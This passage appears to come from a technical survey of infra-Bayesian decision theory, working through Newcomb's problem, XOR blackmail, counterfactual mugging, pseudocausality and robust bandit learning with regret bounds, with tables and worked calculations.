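This defence justifies the agent's choices, but the updated state still isn't an opinion about Y, and an agent that reported it as its view would mislead people. The state can also become useless if the agent's goals change. Suppose the designer decides after X = 0 that a correct prediction after X = 1 would have been worth nothing. The agent then needs new values of *b*, which it cannot calculate from the updated pairs because they no longer contain any probabilities for what happens when X = 1. The original set together with the evidence seems the better candidate for the agent's belief, and the updated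 pairs summarise it for one plan and one utility function. A designer who expects to revise the utilities or question the agent about the world should store the original set as well.

The dependence on the plan also limits how much work the update saves. To calculate *b*, the agent must know what it would have done on the excluded branches, or at least what that would have been worth, so it can't use the rule to avoid thinking about those branches.

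### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Much of this was already in the economics literature. Hanany and Klibanoff credit Mark Machina (1989) and Edward McClennen (1990) with the idea that later choices should depend on earlier ones. Their own paper showed how a maximin agent can follow its plans after any observation that every distribution in its set gives positive probability.

Appel and Kosoy at first considered a consistent update rule one of their innovations. Kosoy later wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper already had the correct rule, in an equivalent form that treats beliefs as rankings of actions and does not use pairs (*m*, *b*). That is a fair description of the general method, but the urn example shows that Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferred *h* does not ensure that an agent follows its plans. The pairs are also practical because an agent can update them repeatedly without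 going back to the start, combine them under a prior over hypotheses, and store them as a list of corners.

On AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism was built on imprecise probability and was mainly new in connecting that field to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. This connection provides a way to handle predictors, as well as guarantees for learners whose hypotheses describe only part of their environment. Kosoy has since doubted that the new update rule was necessary for those guarantees, and considers good learning algorithms more important in practice.

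## Representing an environment that predicts the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds 1. The opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. A predictor examined the agent earlier and put 10 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent box. The agent knows all this when it chooses.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
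|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the two central arguments. The argument for taking one box is that if the predictor is usually right, an agent that does so will probably find 10 in it, while an agent that takes both will probably get only 1. This argument follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes the action. The argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both always adds 1. This argument follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about it.

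### What goes wrong with a plain credal set

Suppose the agent's credal set contains every probability *q* that the opaque box is full. Taking one box has expected utility 10*q*, and taking both has expected utility 10*q* + 1. The lower expectations are 0 and 1, so a maximin agent takes both boxes.

A narrower set doesn't help. Taking both is better by exactly 1 at every value of *q*, so maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all require it whichever values the set contains. The calculation repeats the causal argument, because it holds the contents of the box fixed while the agent's action varies. (Not everyone who takes both boxes accepts that argument. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to the dominance principle behind it, and defend taking both on other grounds.)

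If the predictor never errs, two of the four cells in the table cannot occur. One of them is the worst case for taking one box, where that box is empty. As with the drivers who cut in on a cautious car, the set contains the right possibilities but doesn't specify which policy leads to which possibility.

For a problem this small, the designer could give each policy its own set, with a full box for the policy of taking one and an empty box for the policy of taking both. The guarantees are then 10 and 1. But learning theory usually works with simpler environments, which give the probabilities of the next observation based on the agent's latest action and what has happened so far. Such an environment cannot depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Infra-Bayesianism offers a way to represent this dependence using these simpler environments.

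### Giving failed predictions unlimited value

The construction has three steps.

1. List every deterministic policy the agent could follow. In Newcomb's problem there are two.
2. For each policy, write down an ordinary environment in which the predictor has already predicted that policy. In one environment the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, and in the other it is empty whatever the agent does.
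3. Add a rule that if the agent ever contradicts the prediction, the history ends and the agent receives unlimited value. Appel and Kosoy call this outcome Nirvana.

The agent then applies maximin to the whole set of environments.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Take both | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

An adversary never chooses an environment that gives the agent unlimited value, so each policy is left with only the environment that predicts it correctly. The agent therefore takes one box. It never expects to reach Nirvana, whose only role is to exclude false predictions from the worst case.

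The construction works only if, for every policy, the set includes an environment that predicts it correctly. If the designer left out the environment that predicts one box, taking one box would have unlimited value even in the worst case, and the agent would pursue a reward that doesn't exist. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which formalizes the construction, therefore requires every policy to have at least one possible result without Nirvana.

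A large finite reward is often enough, but not if the agent is unlikely to expose a false prediction. Suppose a false prediction lowers the agent's payoff from 10 to 1, and the agent has only a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The adversary will still use that prediction unless the reward for exposing it is more than about 9,000. The same problem arises when the agent would expose the prediction only far in the future and discounts later rewards.

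The policies also have to be deterministic. If an agent tossed its own coin to choose between one box and two, it would contradict either prediction half the time, so every environment would give it unlimited value. To avoid this, the designer can treat the coin as part of the environment and tossing it as an action. The designer then has to specify whether the predictor can foresee how the coin lands, which matters as much here as it does with opponents who see the agent's coin.

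In the Death in Damascus problem, for example, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where it expects the agent. Suppose escaping is worth 10, being caught is worth 0, and tossing a coin to choose the city reduces the value by 1. If Death can foresee the agent's decision to toss the coin but not how it lands, tossing it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Going straight to either city is worth 0, so the agent tosses the coin. If Death can also foresee how the coin lands, tossing it is worth −1.

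### Removing the probability of failed predictions

A later version of infra-Bayesianism drops the infinite reward. If the agent contradicts a prediction, that history's probability becomes zero and is not reassigned to other histories. The probabilities of the remaining histories then add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the probability of a contradiction.

This deters the adversary only if the agent assigns utility 0 to the best outcome and negative utility to every other outcome. Missing probability then adds 0 to the total, which is as good for the agent as the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem the best conceivable outcome is 11, so taking one box is worth −1 if the predictor expects it, and taking both is worth −10 if the predictor expects that. Either choice is worth 0 if it contradicts the prediction. The worst case is −1 for taking one box and −10 for taking both, so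 the agent again takes one box.

The sets in this version are "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to one partially. A distribution belongs to degree 0.99 if the set contains a copy of it with every probability multiplied by 0.99, but no copy with a larger multiplier. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every distribution belongs fully or not at all.

The model that uses these sets is a fuzzy supra-POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent sees only part of the current state. Here the hidden state records which policy the predictor expects and what the agent has observed so far. At the start of each episode, the adversary picks the predicted policy. If the agent's action fits that policy, the rules of the problem determine the next observation. If it doesn't, there is no next state, and the probability disappears.

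### XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

In XOR blackmail, there is a 1% chance that termites have infested the agent's house, which would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of these".)

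Once the letter arrives, an agent using evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. An agent using causal decision theory refuses, because paying doesn't remove termites.

Refusing is better when we compare whole policies. An agent that pays receives the letter whenever its house is sound, so it loses $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1 million with probability 0.01. An agent that refuses receives the letter only when its house has termites, so its only loss is $1 million with probability 0.01. The expected loss is $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so paying costs an extra $990 on average and prevents no damage.

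The fuzzy model gives the same answer. In this table, as in the one after it, the best outcome counts as 0.

| Agent's policy | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −0.01099 | 0 | −0.01099 |
| Refuse | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refusing agent will pay, the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites. The agent then contradicts the prediction, and the probability of those cases disappears. In the other 1%, no letter arrives and the termites cost $1 million. The total is −0.01, so the adversary gains nothing from this false prediction. The other false prediction, that a paying agent will refuse, helps the agent because losses occur only in the cases with termites, where the agent pays and so contradicts the prediction.

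In counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The policy of paying gains (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, and the policy of refusing gains nothing.

But an agent using either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay after heads, because the coin has already landed and paying neither causes a gain nor gives evidence of one. Before the toss, such an agent would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay after heads.

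| Agent's policy | Predicted to pay | Predicted to refuse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −5,050 | −5,000 | −5,050 |
| Refuse | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy of paying, and its update rule makes it follow that policy after heads. In the version where Nirvana has unlimited value, if the predictor expects payment, the rule carries over a constant of 5,000 from the tails branch, which is half of $10,000. Paying is then worth 5,000 − 50 = 4,950, while refusing leads to Nirvana. If the predictor expects refusal, the constant is 0, so refusing is worth 0 and paying leads to Nirvana. The worst case is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays the $100.

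Whether paying is rational in a single encounter is debatable, since an agent that has seen heads knows that paying will only lose it money. The case for paying is the same as for following any good plan, and it is stronger for an agent that expects many such encounters, since that agent gains by always paying.

### Predictors that make mistakes

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent makes. In the original Newcomb's problem the two policies are then worth

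one box: 10*a*

both boxes: 11(1 − *a*) + *a* = 11 − 10*a*

Taking one box is better when 20*a* is above 11, or *a* is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.8, taking one box is worth 8 and taking both is worth 3. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) conditions on the choice with the same payoffs and accuracy, and also finds that an agent taking both boxes has an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 11. With payoffs of $1,000 and $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough to make taking one box better.

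Aryal and colleagues extend the calculation to an agent that takes one box with probability *p*. Their predictor reads the policy and predicts one box with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). The agent's expected utility is ten times that probability, plus 1 − *p* for the transparent box:

expected utility = 11 − 10*a* + *p*(20*a* − 11)

The expected utility rises with *p* when *a* is above 0.55 and falls when *a* is below it, so one of the two pure policies is always best. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth 5.5. In a simulation, the infra-Bayesian agent made the best choice at each accuracy. However, it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy exactly, so each policy had a single expected utility and considering the worst case made no difference.

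Randomizing can help if the agent is unsure of the predictor's accuracy, *a*. Suppose *a* is between 0.5 and 0.9. Taking one box guarantees an expected payoff of 5, and taking both guarantees 2. An agent that takes one box half the time and both boxes otherwise gets (10*a* + 11 − 10*a*)/2 = 5.5 whatever the accuracy, and no policy guarantees more. In this game it doesn't matter whether the predictor can foresee the agent's coin flip, because the transparent box adds 1 whether or not the opaque box is full.

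A single accuracy figure for both choices can be misleading. As Neal notes, Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a predictor can be highly accurate overall without being accurate both about people who take one box and about people who take two. If 95% of people take both boxes, a predictor that always expects this is right 95% of the time. But the opaque box is then always empty, so anyone who takes it alone gets nothing. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracies for the two groups add up to more than 1.1, and in this example they add up to 1 (0 for people who take one box and 1 for people who take both).

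How the predictor works may matter more. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could exist today by exploiting statistical patterns, and that people who face one should take both boxes. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. Anyone deciding could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box, because the simulation's choice determines what goes into the real box.

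Suppose a predictor relies on age and school grades, and is right 60% of the time for both groups. A person who changes their mind about the boxes doesn't change their age or grades, so the prediction stays the same. The right infra-Bayesian model is then a plain credal set over the boxes' contents, and the agent takes both boxes, as Neal recommends. The threshold of 0.55 applies only if a different policy would have led to a different prediction. A designer whose software agent faces a predictor should therefore find out what the predictor examines. If it reads the agent's code, writing a different policy also changes the prediction, so even under causal decision theory, the designer should build an agent that takes one box.

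### When the agent can see what is in the box

The construction can fail if both boxes are transparent. A policy then has to specify what the agent does for each case, seeing the main box empty and seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is perfect. In the empty-box version of the problem, the predictor fills the main box unless it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the main one empty. In the full-box version, the predictor fills the main box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

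| If empty, take | If full, take | Empty-box version: true value | Empty-box version: worst case | Full-box version: true value | Full-box version: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| one | both | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| both | one | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| both | both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the empty-box version, the agent finds the best policy, which is to take only the one box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Because the agent would take only an empty box and get nothing, it never sees one. If the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes, the box would be empty, and the agent would prove the prediction wrong by taking only that box.

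In the full-box version, an agent can get 10 by being disposed to take only one box when it sees that the box is full. But if the environment contains a false prediction that this agent always takes both, the box is empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as it always would with an empty box, and gets 1. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the agent never sees a full box. The policy of always taking both has the same worst case of 1, so maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer the policy that gets 10 when predicted correctly.

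*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes the general difference between these cases. A perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent must be willing to make a bad situation worse so that the situation never arises, as in XOR blackmail and the empty-box version. It does cause trouble when the agent must give something up in a good situation so that the situation can arise at all, because a false prediction can then keep the agent from ever showing what it would have done.

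Causal and evidential decision theory do no better here. Schwarz, describing a class on Newcomb's problem, notes that an agent using evidential decision theory takes both boxes when both are transparent. The agent can already see the contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. Few of Schwarz's students who took one box in the original problem were reasoning this way, since many of them agreed that their argument also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

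### When the method finds the best policy

These cases differ in whether they satisfy a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if there is a best policy *P* such that any policy whose possible histories are all compatible with *P* is also a best policy. An agent that follows *P* therefore can never be stuck with the results of a worse policy without doing something that reveals it isn't following that policy.

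The full-box version violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes has only one possible history, in which the box is empty and the agent takes both. That history is also compatible with one of the two best policies, which takes both if the box is empty and one if it is full. But that policy is worth 10, while always taking both is worth 1. The other best policy, which always takes one box, fails in the same way because its actions are compatible with the history of an agent that takes one if the box is empty and both if it is full.

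A theorem about the fuzzy model covers an agent that faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly, with a discount factor that approaches 1, so that the agent cares more and more about later episodes. The best worst-case value in the model then approaches the best true value in the problem, and any family of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the problem.

The proof relies on the probability the adversary loses by making false predictions. If a false prediction makes the agent's best policy do worse than it should, the agent has some chance of contradicting it. After each such episode, at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of the previous probability remains. After many episodes almost none is left, so the total harm is limited.

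Repetition matters when the predictor has a small error rate. Suppose the predictor in the full-box version fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it full. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes when the main one is empty and only the main one when it is full, an adversary can falsely predict that the agent will always take both. In 99% of cases the agent then finds an empty box and gets 1, which is 10 below the best outcome. In the other 1%, it takes the full box alone and contradicts the prediction. The worst case is −9.9. Always taking both boxes is also worth −9.9, because the agent gets 11 in the 1% of cases with a full box. A single episode therefore doesn't separate the two policies.

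Over 100 episodes, the chance that the false prediction goes unexposed every time is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The worst average for the better policy is now about −3.7, while always taking both still averages −9.9. After about 900 episodes, the adversary can do no better than predict the agent correctly, and the better policy's worst average is −1, the result of finding 10 in the box every time. In the version with unlimited value, by contrast, a 1% chance of exposing the false prediction is enough to rule it out in a single episode.

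*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes other ways to handle perfect predictors. The agent can occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, and the predictor knows this, so every false prediction has some chance of being exposed. A designer can instead assign an infinitesimal probability to the situation that would expose a false prediction, which is enough if exposure has unlimited value. A designer can also drop the requirement that a hypothesis be a set of ordinary environments, and directly assign each policy its own set of results.

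With this last approach, maximin always finds the policy with the best guarantee, as long as distant changes in the policy have little effect on the present. This condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to do so forever, because a single change in the remote future would then affect whether the predictor fills the box now.

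Some defenders of infra-Bayesianism treat pseudocausality as a test of whether a problem is fair. Every decision theory fails in some contrived problem, such as one that pays everyone except its users, and nobody counts such failures against it. But the full-box version doesn't seem unfair in this way, because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do, and the agent could get 10 by being disposed to take one box. A better defence is that real predictors make mistakes, and any chance of a revealing mistake can restore pseudocausality, though the agent may need many episodes to benefit.

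The failure also led one critic to suggest that the theory accounts only for the statistics of an environment, and not for what makes an agent's choice logically determine the prediction. Kosoy replied that the hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems, so an agent should be able to learn them from far less data than trial and error would require, but granted that the criticism is partly right, since an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn. The calculations above all avoid this issue by assuming that the agent already has the right hypothesis.

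### Whether this is evidential decision theory in disguise

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like one that uses evidential decision theory and gives no credence to failed predictions. Nirvana merely hides this assumption in Newcomb's problem, but the two theories disagree about XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. An agent using evidential decision theory first updates on what it has observed, such as the letter or the result of the coin toss, and then considers what each action would be evidence of. The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies by their value before any observation, and its update rule preserves that comparison.

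This difference comes from choosing whole policies, not from how failed predictions are treated. An agent that used evidential decision theory to choose a policy in advance would also refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger. This would be close to updateless decision theory, which applies a single prior to whole policies.

Evidential decision theory and infra-Bayesianism also treat statistical patterns differently. If a predictor bases its prediction on age and grades, a person's choice may still be good evidence of the prediction, and evidential decision theory then recommends taking one box. An infra-Bayesian agent takes one box only if its hypotheses make the prediction depend on its policy. Aryal and colleagues make a similar point when they say that both agents take one box, but that the evidential agent does so for the wrong reason because it misrepresents the causal structure.

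The infra-Bayesian agent also needs no probabilities for its own actions. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, and Bayes' rule doesn't define the result if the agent is certain it won't take that action. The infra-Bayesian agent instead works out the worst case for each policy, including those it is certain to reject.

### Whether the worst case is essential

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the agent has to assume the worst. It could assume the best instead, provided that failed predictions have a value of minus infinity. In Newcomb's problem, the best case is then 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the agent still takes one box. Shah also doubted that risk aversion could justify worst-case reasoning, since the results about predictors don't seem to depend on it.

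Kosoy agreed that the opposite trick, in which a failed prediction is infinitely bad and the agent assumes the best, gives the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. The two parts have to match, because if the agent assumed the worst instead, it would expect every policy to end in a failed prediction and have no reason to prefer any of them.

Kosoy argues that an agent should assume the worst case rather than the best, because only the worst-case assumption guarantees a minimum expected utility. If an agent can learn every hypothesis in some class, and the true environment satisfies one of them, then a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about as much expected utility as that hypothesis guarantees.

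A small change to Newcomb's problem shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the predictor is perfect, but the agent knows only that a full box holds between 0.5 and 20. Taking both boxes yields 1. An agent that assumes the best takes one box, hoping for 20, and may end up with 0.5, while an agent that assumes the worst takes both boxes and is certain of 1. The methods agree in the original problem because each policy has only one possible result once failed predictions are excluded. They can disagree when something besides the prediction is uncertain.

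Shah's point therefore holds for predictors but not for adversaries. Both methods can link a policy to a prediction of that policy, so success in Newcomb's problem is not evidence for maximin.

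## Learning while an adversary chooses the outcomes

The agents discussed so far knew their credal sets before they acted. A learner instead starts with several candidate descriptions of its environment and must work out which to rely on as it acts, possibly while an opponent tries to mislead it.

### Robust bandits

In a bandit problem (named after slot machines), a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's outcome. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set over outcomes instead of a single distribution. In Kosoy and Pathak's setup, the adversary first secretly picks one hypothesis from a list that the learner knows. Each of T rounds then has three steps.

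1. The learner picks an action.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.
3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution. The learner sees the outcome and collects the reward.

A hypothesis's guaranteed value is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. A maximin agent that knew the true hypothesis could secure this much in every round, so it serves as the benchmark:

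learning regret = T × (guaranteed value under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

Regret here measures a learner's performance and is unrelated to the minimax-regret decision rule. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round approaches 0.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, each of which pays 1 or nothing, and two hypotheses.

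| | Chance that A pays | Chance that B pays | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-hypothesis | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.6, from A |
| B-hypothesis | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5, from B |

Over 10,000 rounds, a simple learner can start with A, which has the better guarantee if the A-hypothesis is true, and switch permanently to B if its total reward ever falls 200 below 0.6 times the number of rounds played. If the A-hypothesis is true, the chance that it switches is below 0.0004, and its expected regret is at most about 1.

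If the B-hypothesis is true, the adversary does the most damage by letting A pay only 20% of the time. The learner then switches after about 500 rounds, having earned 150 less than the B-hypothesis guarantees. The adversary could prevent the switch by letting A pay 60% of the time, but the learner would then earn 0.6 per round, more than the 0.5 it could have secured by knowing the truth.

For a million rounds, the same confidence requires a threshold of 2,000, and the worst regret is about 1,500. A hundred times as many rounds produce ten times the regret, so regret grows as the square root of T.

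### The best action in hindsight

Work on adversarial bandits usually makes no assumption about the reward each action gives. It measures regret, the difference between the learner's total reward and the total that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. A standard algorithm, Exp3, keeps a weight for each action, picks actions with probabilities based on the weights, and raises an action's weight when it yields a reward. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as the square root of the product of T and the number of actions.

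This benchmark, the reward of the best action in hindsight, is at least as high as the guaranteed value. If some action guarantees 0.6, always playing it would have earned an expected 0.6 or more per round, and the best action in hindsight does at least as well. With finitely many actions, Exp3 therefore also works for robust bandits, without using the list of hypotheses.

The two benchmarks differ when nobody is hostile. Suppose A gives a reward 80% of the time and B does so 90% of the time. Both hypotheses are true, since both allow these rates. The simple learner stays with A and averages 0.8, well above the benchmark of 0.6, but never discovers that B is better. Exp3 would move towards B.

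Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis also exploits environments that aren't adversarial. It must earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the hypotheses also included one that B gives a reward at least 85% of the time, a low-regret learner would have to average about 0.85 here. How much a learner gains from a non-adversarial environment therefore depends on how specific its hypotheses are.

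A weaker benchmark is worth accepting because the regret bound for the stronger one becomes useless when there are many actions. With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, the square root of their product is 100,000, ten times the largest possible total reward. Hypotheses can help by linking actions, so that trying one action gives the learner information about others.

The hindsight benchmark also scores a constant action against the opponent's actual moves, but an opponent that reacts to the agent might have moved differently if the agent had played that action throughout. The guaranteed value holds against any reaction that the true hypothesis allows.

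Adversarial bandits are one case of agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak say that when a learner only has to label examples, agnostic learning takes too much computation on many natural problems where learning under realizability is easy. They add that in reinforcement learning, it usually requires too much data, whatever the computing power. Robust bandits assume more than agnostic learning does, but they don't require a complete description of the environment.

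### The exponential cost of long episodes

The same framework covers multi-step tasks. Each round is then an episode of H steps, and the learner's "action" is its whole policy for the episode. The hindsight benchmark is especially unreasonable for these tasks.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a short proof using a version of matching pennies. Both players choose heads or tails H times in each episode, but only their last two choices count, one from each player, and the learner gets 1 if they match. The opponent tosses a fair coin every time, so any learner wins half the episodes on average.

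Suppose H is 20 and there are 1,000 episodes. The opponent's first 19 tosses can form 524,288 different patterns, so nearly every episode has its own pattern. A policy chosen in hindsight can use the pattern to identify the episode and match the last toss almost every time. The learner falls nearly 500 short of this policy, although it had nothing to learn. In general, the regret is at least a quarter of the number of episodes until that number reaches 2^(H−2), which is 262,144 here.

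In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for a learner that can't see the opponent's moves. Their example works like a combination lock that opens after H correct binary choices. The code stays the same, but the opponent scrambles what the learner sees along the way, so the learner gets information only from the final reward. Finding the code is as hard as finding one good action among 2^H. Over K episodes, the regret against the best policy in hindsight is at least proportional to the smaller of √(2^H × K) and K.

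Neither example is a problem if the benchmark is the guaranteed value. In matching pennies, this value is 1/2 when the opponent can't see the learner's current move, and the learner can achieve it by tossing a coin. In the lock game, the opponent controls the rewards as well as the moves between states, so it can withhold the high reward whatever the learner does. The guaranteed value is therefore only the low reward, which the learner gets without knowing the code.

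Under the new benchmark, failing to open the lock no longer counts as regret, but the lock is no easier to open. If a designer added a hypothesis for each possible code, under which entering that code guarantees the high reward, the regret would again be exponential. The designer must therefore limit the hypotheses to patterns that a learner could find in a reasonable time.

### Linear constraints

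Kosoy introduced robust bandits, originally called "imprecise bandits", in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The paper's regret bounds apply to hypotheses that consist of linear constraints.

For example, suppose the learner sets a dial *x* anywhere from −1 to 1. The outcome is a point (*y*₁, *y*₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is *y*₁ + *y*₂/2. The true hypothesis specifies only that *y*₁ averages 0.5*x*, so the adversary chooses *y*₂. At *x* = 1, *y*₁ averages 0.5 and the adversary can push the average of *y*₂ down to −0.87, so the guaranteed average reward is about 0.07, the highest of any setting.

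The learner doesn't know that the slope is 0.5. The dial has infinitely many settings, so Exp3 can't treat each as a separate action, but the learner can use results at one setting to learn about the others.

Kosoy proved that regret grows as √T for a large class of such problems. Kosoy and Pathak explain that no learner can do better in general, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, which already have a regret lower bound of √T. In those bandits, the constraint fixes the average reward exactly.

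The bound also depends on the angle at which the constraint meets the edge of the outcome space. If the slope were 1, the constraint at *x* = 1 would touch the disc only at (1, 0), and the guaranteed reward would be 1. With a slope of 0.99, the adversary could push *y*₂ down to −0.14, and the guaranteed reward would fall to 0.92. A 1% error in the slope therefore causes an 8% error in the guaranteed reward. To limit this sensitivity, the results require each hypothesis's constraint to cross the edge at no less than some minimum angle.

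A forum post about this work, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, describes it as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesianism would need impossible amounts of data. Infra-Bayesianism passed the test. There was no computationally efficient algorithm at the time, which according to the post was because nobody had got around to finding one.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy developed a theory for much more general classes of hypotheses. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for hypotheses that assign each action a single distribution. A learner should always either earn a good reward or gain evidence, and the coefficient measures how badly the learner can do at both at once.

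Appel and Kosoy use a one-directional distance to compare the learner's current estimate of what each action does with a hypothesis. If the estimated distribution for an action belongs to the hypothesis's credal set, the distance is 0, because the hypothesis allows that distribution. Otherwise, it is the squared Hellinger distance to the nearest distribution in the set. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions with chances of payment *u* and *v* is 1 − √(*uv*) − √((1−*u*)(1−*v*)).

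In one version, the coefficient for an estimate *N* is

dec = min over *p*, max over *M*, of [ *V*(*M*) − *R*(*p*, *N*) − γ × *D*(*p*, *N*, *M*) ]

Here *p* is the learner's probability distribution over actions, *M* is a hypothesis, and *V*(*M*) is its guaranteed value. *R* is the predicted reward of *p* under the estimate, and *D* is the average distance from the estimate to the hypothesis. γ is the amount of reward treated as equal to one unit of evidence.

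In the earlier two-action example, suppose the estimate is that A gives a reward 40% of the time and B 50%. Always playing B earns all that the B-hypothesis guarantees. But the A-hypothesis guarantees 0.6 from playing A, and playing B gives no evidence against that hypothesis, because 50% lies within its range for B. Playing A does give evidence against it, because 40% is outside its range for A, which is 60% to 100%, at a distance of about 0.02.

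If γ is 100, the best mixture plays A about 5% of the time, and the coefficient is about 0.005. Playing A less often would risk missing the 0.6 that the A-hypothesis predicts, and playing it more often would lose too much reward if the B-hypothesis is true.

The algorithm built on this idea updates its estimate each round, finds the best mixture and picks an action from it. It uses a closely related coefficient that replaces γ with a limit ε² on the average distance:

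dec(ε) = min over γ of [ max(dec, 0) + γε² ]

The regret is at most about 2T times this coefficient, plus a term for estimates that are too optimistic. This term is needed because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. In Appel and Kosoy's example, one true hypothesis is that an action returns at least 0.7. The action returns 0.8, but the learner keeps predicting 0.9. This overvalues the action every time without ever conflicting with the hypothesis.

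The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside what it allows. A separate pessimistic bettor profits if rewards keep falling below the market's predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit indefinitely, because its wealth can't exceed that total, and this limits both kinds of error.

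If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good estimates are possible, a learner can keep its regret growing only as T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can do this. The bounds are less precise about the exact rate. For example, when the coefficient shrinks as √ε, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), leaving aside the contribution from estimation.

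For linear constraints, the new bound still grows as √T, but it is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than to its square. With 20 dimensions, it is 20 times smaller, apart from constants and logarithms. However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

### Bounds for episodes

Appel and Kosoy also improved the growth rate for learning over episodes. In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states at each step, S′ the total number of states across all steps, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

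| Work | Benchmark | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | guaranteed value if the opponent can't see the current action | H² × (SAK²)^(1/3) |
| Appel and Kosoy | guaranteed value if the opponent can see it | H × √(S³AK) |
| Liu and colleagues | guaranteed value against the policies the opponent really used | H^(3/2) × S′ × √(AK) |

Tian and colleagues' bound grows as K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy's grows as √K, but it increases much faster with the number of states, S. Appel and Kosoy also scale rewards so that an episode is worth at most about 1, which accounts for one factor of the episode length, H, in the difference between the bounds. After adjusting for this, Appel and Kosoy's bound is smaller only when K exceeds S⁷ × A, where A is the number of actions. For 10 states and 5 actions, that is about 50 million episodes.

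The benchmarks also differ. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Appel and Kosoy's adversary can respond to the action the learner actually takes, which makes the adversary stronger but the benchmark weaker. In matching pennies, the learner can guarantee only 0 against such an adversary, so a learner that never wins has no regret. A designer who knows that the adversary can't see the learner's coin toss can recover the value of 1/2 by treating the toss as an action and including a hypothesis that it wins half the time.

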